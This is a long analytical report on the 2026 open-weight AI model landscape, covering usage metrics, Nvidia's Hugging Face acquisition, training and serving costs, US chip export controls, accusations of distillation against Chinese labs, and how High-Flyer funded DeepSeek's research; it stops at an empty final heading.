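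TheCUBE Research goes too far in concluding that small models are the "economic center" of open AI. As Friedman points out, a download count measures how often a file is retrieved, not computing or revenue. A search program may fetch a tiny model each time it starts, while a cloud company can download Kimi K3.1 Pro once and serve it to thousands of customers. The 83 per cent also includes the automatic downloads of old models that Longpre and colleagues excluded.

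Their figures still support the weaker claim that most people download small models. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users with powerful hardware pulled up the average.

Small models also explain much of Qwen's lead. Praas and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters had more than 750 million downloads in 2025, compared with more than 500 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, while Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert describes adoption of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot at the start of 2026 as "quite limited". The models that now lead the rankings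 came out after that.

### Counting tokens

The number of tokens a model processes measures use more directly than downloads do, because it increases with every request. The best-known public source is OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models through one account and publishes rankings of their use. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because the service has a limited range of models and users, and its figures overrepresent models that customers can't easily reach through another service.

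OpenRouter also misses a lot of the use of both closed and open models. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in its totals, and neither does a hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers. Its rankings are useful for tracking the preferences of programmers who often switch between models, but they are a poor basis for estimating a developer's share of all AI use.

Open-weight developers look much less important when closed models are also counted. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue in which closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. By those figures, customers paid nearly five times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. A developer with a large share of downloads can therefore receive only a tiny part of AI spending.

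### Derived models and the products built on them

A derived model is made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise altering another model's weights. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. The Qwen figure is 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen-derived models a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not depend on new releases from Alibaba.

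Derived models are better evidence of influence than downloads because somebody chose to build on the original, though a derivative may be only a conversion to another file format. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them.

The count also leaves out models that companies build and keep private. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hugging Face's download figures don't include the programmers who use Composer 2, so they understate Moonshot's influence, though nobody outside these companies can tell by how much.

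Cursor avoided the cost of pretraining by starting from a published model. Other American developers do the same. According to The AI Wire, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that they released in 2026 are built on Chinese models.

A market can therefore look competitive while depending on very few suppliers. Suppose ten coding products each have 10 per cent of customers, which gives an HHI of 1,000. If six of them use one base model and four use another, the HHI for base models is 60² + 40² = 5,200. A flaw in the more popular base model could affect 60 per cent of customers, although fine-tuning may remove some flaws. Moonshot's power over Cursor will come when Cursor wants a newer base model, because Moonshot decides whether to publish one and on what terms.

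### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Distribution is more concentrated than development, because so many developers rely on Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Nvidia's announcement, the platform has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and Hugging Face's chief executive made the first approach.

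Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer, continue to support rival chips and cloud services, and not require users to run anything on Nvidia hardware. The promise matters to AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which compete with Nvidia and had invested in Hugging Face. They will receive part of the purchase price but lose their stake in a platform that none of the chip makers controlled.

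Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interprets the purchase as an attempt by Nvidia to gain more control over the software and tools that AI developers use. Nvidia could benefit without excluding anyone, by making its own chips the default option or ranking models that run well on them higher in search results. But developers can post weights elsewhere, and permissive licences allow anyone to host a copy. If Hugging Face openly favoured Nvidia, developers would have a reason to leave, though moving millions of models and the tools that fetch them would take time.

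Nvidia already publishes more open models and datasets on Hugging Face than anyone else, including over 500 models, but it isn't among the ten most downloaded developers in the 2024–2025 figures from Longpre and colleagues. The purchase gives it a position in open models that it had not gained by releasing its own.

It will also give Nvidia control of the best evidence about concentration. Hugging Face publishes each model's download figures for only the past 30 days, so Longpre and colleagues needed Hugging Face's internal databases to reconstruct the earlier years. Anyone extending their deduplicated record beyond August 2025 will need Nvidia's cooperation.

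## What it costs to build and run such a model

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, a figure that leaves out the other costs of developing the model. Only about a dozen developers release open-weight models anywhere near the frontier, though thousands of companies could afford that sum. The chips for such a run are also scarce, especially in China.

### How much computation training takes

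A simple rule gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how the parameters should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. The rule ignores some of the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, so it slightly underestimates the computation for models trained on long texts.

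For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged about 340 trillion operations a second.

The rule also gives rough figures for 2026 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 series, gives the parameters and tokens for V4 Pro and V4 Flash. *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, gives them for GLM-5. The last two columns of the table assume that every processor worked as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3 and cost $2 an hour.

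| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | GPU-hours at V3's speed | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 million | $11 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | $16 million |

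The dollar figures for the 2026 models are extrapolations and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Newer chips do more work in an hour but cost more to rent. The operation counts are more reliable. V4 Flash took less computation than V3, although its base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's best model took three times as much computation as V3.

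Kimi K3 probably cost even more to train. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives it 104 billion active parameters, based on the model's released configuration. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, training would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, six times as many as V3, and cost $33 million at the same prices.

### What DeepSeek's figure leaves out

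DeepSeek reached its total by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It never claimed that this was the whole cost of V3. The figure leaves out:

- earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes. Any failed runs would be among these, since DeepSeek says it never had to return the final run to an earlier saved state.
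- salaries, and the cost of collecting and preparing the data.
- the cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, apart from a notional rent for the 57 days that the run would occupy it.

The last omission is large because a laboratory needs processors for experiments all year. Renting the same cluster for a full year at $2 an hour per processor would cost about $36 million, more than six times the published figure.

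Outsiders have checked DeepSeek's figures for the final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's own count. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. The check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but it can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek used, and it doesn't estimate the cost of the earlier research. Any estimate of the total cost would have to start with how many chips High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought and how long DeepSeek used them.

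Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is more informative than V3's dollar figure alone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on the faster H100, eleven times as many as V3. Llama also has eleven times as many active parameters, so V3's mixture-of-experts design alone could account for most of the saving. Both GPU-hour figures are for final runs, so comparing them is fairer than comparing V3's $5.576 million with another company's entire budget.

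Other low training costs are harder to assess. A source close to the project told CNBC that Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is plausible for a final run, but the source is anonymous and the figure has no breakdown.

A company with $16 million could therefore pay for one run the size of V4 Pro's and still be unable to make the model. To finish pretraining as quickly as DeepSeek did with V3, it would need about 6,000 processors of the same speed running at once, and engineers who can keep them working together for weeks. It would also have to pay for the experiments needed to choose which run to attempt. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

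### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Anyone can download them, but very few people own a machine that can hold them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, lists its weight format as MXFP4. That format uses half a byte per weight, so the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding just the weights takes at least 18 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,400 / 80 = 17.5).

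MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for every 32 weights, which adds about 6 per cent to the memory needed and raises the minimum to 19 GPUs. The GPUs need further memory for the cache, a set of intermediate results that the model keeps for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Servers usually contain eight GPUs, so a company would probably need three servers, or 24 GPUs in total. At $2 per GPU-hour, these would cost about $420,000 a year, whether or not anyone used the model.

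K3 uses only 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, which saves computation but not memory. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 208 billion for K3. A processor as fast as those that trained V3 could do that in less than a thousandth of a second. A single user would therefore leave most of the hardware's capacity idle, while a cloud company can spread the cost of the hardware over thousands of customers. For most organisations, renting access from a host is far cheaper than running K3 themselves.

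DeepSeek designed its V4 models to reduce these costs. On a million-token text, V4 Pro needs a tenth of the cache that V3.2 needs and 27 per cent of the computation for each new token. Stored at four bits each, its 1.6 trillion parameters would still fill ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would fit on two or three, which a university department or a medium-sized company could afford.

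### How chip controls affect Chinese developers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between processors. Slow links seriously hinder training because thousands of processors must constantly exchange results. DeepSeek responded by scheduling V3's training so that most of this exchange happened while the processors were calculating, and by storing many numbers in eight bits, which saves memory and time.

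*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that even the most effective controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. This is compatible with the chief executive's complaint, because a developer short of chips can still build a strong model but has fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips abroad. The controls covered physical shipments, so a Chinese company could lawfully use a chip in Malaysia that it couldn't have imported. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

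On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, chip suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (the threshold is equivalent to roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips). Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, and overseas data centres must identify their end users. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and promised to defend Chinese interests. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) says the rule took effect immediately, while Singh gives 19 November.

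The threshold would affect training much more than use. On 330 processors as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, V3's pretraining would have taken about eleven months instead of less than two. The same number of processors could hold 13 copies of Kimi K3, at 24 processors each. Today's advanced chips are faster than the H800, but models have also grown. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt the Chinese companies that train in such data centres. Open-weight models published by early December could not show the effect, because developers had trained them before the rule.

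The controls may already have been less effective than they looked. In a November post on X, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim remains unconfirmed, and even if it is true, the companies may have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

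### Whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

If a Chinese developer trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, American export controls would be much less effective. *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, says that Z.ai did this with its GLM-5 model. It cites Reuters for the claim that Z.ai used only Huawei's Ascend chips and MindSpore software.

The evidence doesn't establish that GLM-5 was trained without Nvidia chips. According to the consultancy Digital Applied, Z.ai had not confirmed what hardware it used for training when the model came out. The company had announced that it trained a smaller image model, GLM-Image, on Ascend chips, but made no such claim for GLM-5. Z.ai's engineers adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip families, including Huawei's, from low-level code up to the software that serves users, according to its technical report, but this describes running the finished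 model. The Decoder also reported that GLM-5 runs on Nvidia chips as well as on several Chinese ones. GLM-5 may still have been trained without Nvidia chips, but its ability to run on Huawei's doesn't show that.

Running a model on Huawei hardware is already practical, but it takes extra work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, explains that the program vLLM supports them through a separate plug-in. The plug-in replaces large parts of vLLM, changes quickly and offers only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. Someone who downloads a new model may therefore have to wait for Ascend support or write some of the code themselves.

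Training is harder, and the clearest documented case is much smaller than a frontier language model. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Chinese Hygon accelerators, about a ninth as many processors as DeepSeek used for V3. The developers had to rewrite individual operations with help from engineers at Sugon, which supplied the servers. Communication between servers also became a bottleneck as they added machines. Their success shows that training on Chinese chips is possible, but at the scale of V4 Pro the same problems would involve thousands of processors.

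### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation can save on both chips and research. A developer can pay once for a closed model's answer to a difficult problem and train on it many times. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

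A closed model can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade another model's attempts, work that the developer would otherwise give to human experts or its own reward model.

Distilling someone else's model is less efficient than distilling one's own. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and then merged their skills into a single model. This student model writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities closer to the specialist's by reducing the reverse KL divergence:

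Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over every possible next token x, where p(x) is the student's probability for that token and q(x) is the specialist's. If the specialist gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the student learns both numbers. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the model chose. Developers of closed models also hide much of the reasoning that precedes an answer, and that reasoning is often what a rival most wants to copy.

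Distillation can't replace pretraining either. If a developer collected 16 million exchanges with a closed model, at a generous 10,000 tokens each, the total would be 160 billion tokens, about 0.5 per cent of V4 Pro's training data. The student model also needs broad knowledge and language skills before the examples are of much use. In later training, however, a few million good examples are a lot. DeepSeek used 1.5 million for V3. Distillation can therefore save much research and expert labour, but it hardly reduces the cost of pretraining, the largest item in the computing bill.

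### The accusations and the replies

American accusations against Chinese developers date back at least to January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made one on television, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

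The most detailed accusation came the same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said that three Chinese laboratories had reached the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often with the help of resellers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges:

- MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
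- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on reasoning, programming, computer use and vision. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000. Some asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and others to produce replies to politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which it says matched named staff. It has since reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

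OpenAI's next public accusation, on 30 September, also targeted Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign, begun in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated V4.1 Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that outside researchers have also suggested that Kimi models and GLM-5.2 may draw on the hidden reasoning of American models.

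Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek has said that OpenAI's answers reached V3's training data through ordinary web pages, but V3 is an older model and the statement doesn't address the accounts Anthropic described. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September Beijing was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

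Distillation is legal and common. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit most customers from using outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about breach of contract and fake accounts. Both companies compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic also cites distillation in arguing for export controls. These interests are a reason to want the underlying records, but they don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic's are detailed enough to be hard to dismiss.

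### How much of the lag distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither side offered a measurement of distillation's effect.

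Anthropic's numbers fit poorly with the official's view. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot makes the stronger model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are equal to only a tenth of the number of examples it used in V3's later training. Quality matters as well as quantity, and Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with American models, a practice Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct collection. Still, if copied answers were the main cause, one would expect the results to match the volume collected more closely.

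Chinese laboratories also save computation by learning from one another's published work, without involving an American model. For GLM-5, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which limits attention to the most relevant earlier tokens. Z.ai reports that this cuts the computation for attention on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It needed 20 billion tokens to adapt its model, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek had used.

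Distillation probably matters most for the final gains on reasoning and programming, the abilities Anthropic says the laboratories targeted. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about three months after K3's weights and has the same total and active parameter counts, which suggests that Moonshot continued training K3. If Moonshot used Astra's answers at all, it probably used them at that stage. A developer that learns from a closed model must wait until it can query that model, so distillation can shorten the developer's lag but can't put it ahead in every area.

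Anthropic says early evidence shows that its recent defences cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. This could have tested whether distillation is the main cause of the short lag. If it were, Chinese models trained afterwards should have fallen further behind. But the laboratories reportedly switched to OpenAI's models, so they may never have run short of answers to train on.

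## How hedge-fund money shaped DeepSeek's research

DeepSeek got its first money and processors, and some of its first staff, from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that chooses its trades with mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and controls both. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. It has since raised more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in two rounds, including about 20 billion yuan from Liang.

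### From share trading to 10,000 processors

Liang and two former classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008 and set up High-Flyer in 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout*. Unlike the founders of most Chinese quantitative funds, none of them had worked abroad or at a trading institution. Their early model used share prices and trading volumes. They tried machine learning in 2016, built it into the firm's products in 2018 and managed more than 90 billion yuan by 2021.

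High-Flyer bought far more GPUs than it needed for trading. Liang told the journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that the firm had 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. Yu reports that the firm's first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 GPUs. Fire-Flyer 2, built in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which works out at about 100,000 yuan ($15,000) per GPU.

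Liang said that a few GPUs would have been enough for investment alone and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had convinced him in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing. He said Chinese cloud companies didn't build clusters for large-scale training until 2022, when self-driving car developers were ready to pay for them. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* attributes the purchase to fear of further American sanctions, a motive Liang didn't mention. High-Flyer had its A100s before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022.

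The engineers also built Fire-Flyer 2 cheaply. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares it with Nvidia's DGX-A100, which joins the eight GPUs in each server with fast dedicated links. Fire-Flyer 2 used PCIe, the ordinary connection for add-on cards, and gave each server one network card instead of nine. Each server cost 60 per cent as much as Nvidia's and did 83 per cent as much arithmetic, so the same money bought 1.38 times as much arithmetic (0.83 / 0.60). The network needed 122 switches, against 1,320 for a DGX cluster of the same size. Altogether, Fire-Flyer 2 cost about half as much.

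Each GPU calculated adjustments to the weights from its own examples, and combining these adjustments took longer over the slower links. The engineers therefore wrote HFReduce, a program that combines them on the servers' ordinary processors while the GPUs carry on calculating. DeepSeek later overlapped communication and calculation in a similar way when it trained V3.

The 83 per cent figure comes from tests of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, and doesn't measure how fast the cluster would train a large language model. When the engineers designed Fire-Flyer 2, many widely used models had fewer than a billion parameters. The engineers later had to add direct links between GPUs for language models. DeepSeek trained V3 on newer H800s, so the 2021 purchase can't account for all its hardware. The chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 GPUs of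 the H800's generation.

### What the fund could afford

High-Flyer was in trouble when it began preparing for DeepSeek. In December 2021, after record losses at some of its funds, it apologised to investors and stopped accepting new money. Bloomberg reports that its assets fell by over a third from a peak of more than $12 billion. By early 2025 they were about 60 billion yuan. Liang nevertheless told Yu in May 2023 that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget for DeepSeek. He said it could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

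High-Flyer's income is not public, but one can estimate it from its assets and returns. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* reports that the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan, about $10 billion, and that its funds returned 56.6 per cent on average in 2025. If a fund ends the year with assets E after a return r, and nobody adds or withdraws money, its gain is

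E × r / (1 + r)

With E = $10 billion and r = 0.57, the gain is about $3.6 billion. A performance fee of 20 per cent would bring in about $0.7 billion, and a management fee of 1 per cent another $0.1 billion. Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese firm, used the same rates to estimate High-Flyer's revenue at more than $700 million.

These rates are Li's assumptions, not High-Flyer's published terms. Many funds charge a performance fee only on gains above a client's previous peak, which would reduce the total for clients still recovering from earlier losses. High-Flyer also has to pay staff, taxes and running costs out of its fees. There is no record of how much of this income reached DeepSeek.

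The 2025 fees also came too late to pay for V3 and R1, which had made DeepSeek famous by the end of January 2025. *創收近49億人民幣！梁文鋒旗下幻方量化2025收益率56.6%* (陳) gives High-Flyer's average return over three years as 85.15 per cent. Dividing 1.8515 by 1.5655, the growth factor for 2025, leaves a return of about 18 per cent for 2023 and 2024 together, or 9 per cent a year. At that return, the same fee rates on roughly $8 billion of assets would have produced only about $0.2 billion a year. That was still many times the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported as the cost of V3's final training run. But it had to cover the fund's own costs as well as DeepSeek's research, salaries and hardware.

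DeepSeek's later spending better shows how long a hedge fund could support it. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) repeats The Information's figures, which put DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure at about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) in 2025. High-Flyer's estimated fees that year were nearly five times as large. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), roughly twice the fees from High-Flyer's outstanding year. High-Flyer could no longer be relied on for that much. *DeepSeek founder's fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants*, in The Business Times, reports that a High-Flyer fund lost 15.7 per cent in one week of July. A fund that ends the year with a loss normally earns no performance fee.

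DeepSeek's customers couldn't make up the difference. Its revenue in those seven months was about 475 million yuan, ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That puts its 2025 revenue at about 48 million yuan, 4 per cent of what it spent on infrastructure that year. Its net loss for the seven months was 715 million yuan, far less than the 11 billion it spent, probably because its accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years.

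### Why Liang did without investors

In 2023, Liang said he was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work. He wanted to do basic research and admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. He told Yu that copying an existing model was cheap because a developer could follow published papers and code, while research cost more because it needed many experiments and comparisons.

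Liang had approached venture capital funds, but they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes at a profit within a few years, so a company that put research first would struggle to raise money from them. High-Flyer already had the processors and engineers. Liang called it "one of our funders" and was still looking for others, but by July 2024 he had no plans to raise money in the short term.

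Liang's approach to hiring also came from High-Flyer. The fund filled its main technical jobs with new graduates and people a year or two out of university, because he thought experienced staff tended to repeat what they had done before. It set no performance targets. DeepSeek first borrowed some of High-Flyer's staff, then recruited in the same way. In their second interview, in July 2024, Liang told Yu that recent graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and a few slightly older people had built DeepSeek-V2, and that none of them had returned from abroad. He thought hard problems attracted talented researchers better than publicity did.

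Publishing its work was part of DeepSeek's appeal to researchers. Liang said that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their ideas, and that a lead protected by secrecy wouldn't last long. He wanted other companies to make products from DeepSeek's models, and said DeepSeek would not follow OpenAI and Mistral towards closed models.

Liang had good reason to sound idealistic in these two interviews, because interviews also help attract recruits. But he gave both before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and several of his statements can be compared with what the company did next.

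### What DeepSeek did with the money

Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese models needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones. He attributed one doubling to their design and training methods and another to their learning less from the same data. Most Chinese developers were using the architecture of Meta's Llama, which was sensible for releasing a product quickly, but DeepSeek tried to improve on it.

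DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, introduced an attention mechanism that uses much less memory. Attention is the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones. In the usual version, the model caches two lists of numbers per earlier token for each of many parallel comparisons: a key, which helps determine whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to pass on.

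DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one much shorter list. Leaving aside a small part that records word order, it works like this:

c = D·h, k = K·c, v = V·c

Here h is the token's representation, and D, K and V are tables of weights the model learns. D compresses h into the short list c, and K and V recover the keys and values from c when the model needs them, so the cache has to hold only c. According to Yu, this cut memory use to 5 to 13 per cent of the usual amount. A server whose cache had room for ten long conversations could then hold about 75 to 200.

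The idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention mechanisms developed. DeepSeek formed a team around it and spent months getting it to work. Liang said anyone at the company could use the training cluster without approval, though managers directed more resources to an idea once it showed promise. An AI researcher told Yu that a proposal to change attention would not have got past the planning stage at most companies.

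V2 also saved computation with a sparse mixture of experts, which DeepSeek kept for V3. DeepSeek priced V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price, and started a price war in China. Liang said the price was slightly above cost. Yu called DeepSeek profitable on this basis, but a small margin on serving customers wouldn't have paid for its research.

DeepSeek did much of V3's training with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil a training run. DeepSeek reduced the errors by scaling small groups of numbers separately and keeping sensitive calculations at higher precision. Getting this right takes a lot of experimenting, but every later run benefits.

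Six months before R1's release, Liang described mathematics and programming as natural testing grounds for AGI because a system could check its own answers there and teach itself, much as programs had learned to play Go. DeepSeek then trained R1 to reason through reinforcement learning on such problems and published the weights, as he had promised.

DeepSeek focused less on consumer products. In 2024 it was the only one of China's seven main language-model start-ups without a consumer app. It later released one, which became very popular after R1. 陳 reports that when the app lost users in 2025, the founder of the software company 360 said Liang had never seriously wanted to make one. That is a rival executive's opinion, but it fits what Liang had told Yu.

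### How much the money explains

A shortage of chips could explain much of the work on efficiency, so hedge-fund money may not be the main reason for these choices. In 2024, Liang complained about export bans, not money. A company that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to save memory and computation, whoever owns it.

The timing partly supports this explanation. DeepSeek developed its new attention mechanism and trained V3 after the export controls began. But High-Flyer's engineers were already saving money on hardware before the controls made it necessary. In 2021, when they could still buy A100s freely, they built Fire-Flyer 2 at half the usual cost.

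The chip shortage may also explain why a hedge fund's money lasted so long. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* argued that DeepSeek had no reason to match American computing budgets while it couldn't buy the best American chips. If it had been able to buy those chips, it might have needed outside investors much sooner, given that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

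Liang's control of both companies is at least as important as the money. Other funds have earned large profits without founding an AI laboratory of this kind. Ningbo Lingjun's funds returned more than High-Flyer's in 2025, but no Lingjun model is among the leading open ones. High-Flyer could support DeepSeek because Liang owned most of the fund and didn't have to persuade partners to give up their share. 陳 puts Liang's stake in High-Flyer at 85 per cent, while Bloomberg had assumed 51 per cent. Either stake would let him decide how to use much of the profit.

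Investor-funded companies have used similar methods, which further weakens the case that hedge-fund money shaped DeepSeek's research. Mistral published a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, before DeepSeek released V2. OpenAI trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning before DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot and Z.ai, which both raised money from outside investors, also build mixture-of-experts models and publish weights.

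IQuest Lab is a more direct comparison because Ubiquant, another large Chinese quantitative fund, backs it. The lab published coding models with up to 40 billion parameters at the start of 2026, so trading profits can pay for open-weight research outside DeepSeek too. But these models are much smaller than V3, and two laboratories are too few to show how such funding usually affects research.

The evidence that hedge-fund money shaped DeepSeek's research is strongest for the company's first two years. High-Flyer gave it a large cluster before it had a product, and Liang could spend months on an attention mechanism that might not have worked. The venture capital firms he approached in 2023 didn't want to fund that kind of research. The money is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's choice of techniques, which other developers also arrived at, and for its open weights, since companies with ordinary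 investors publish theirs too.

### The June 2026 round

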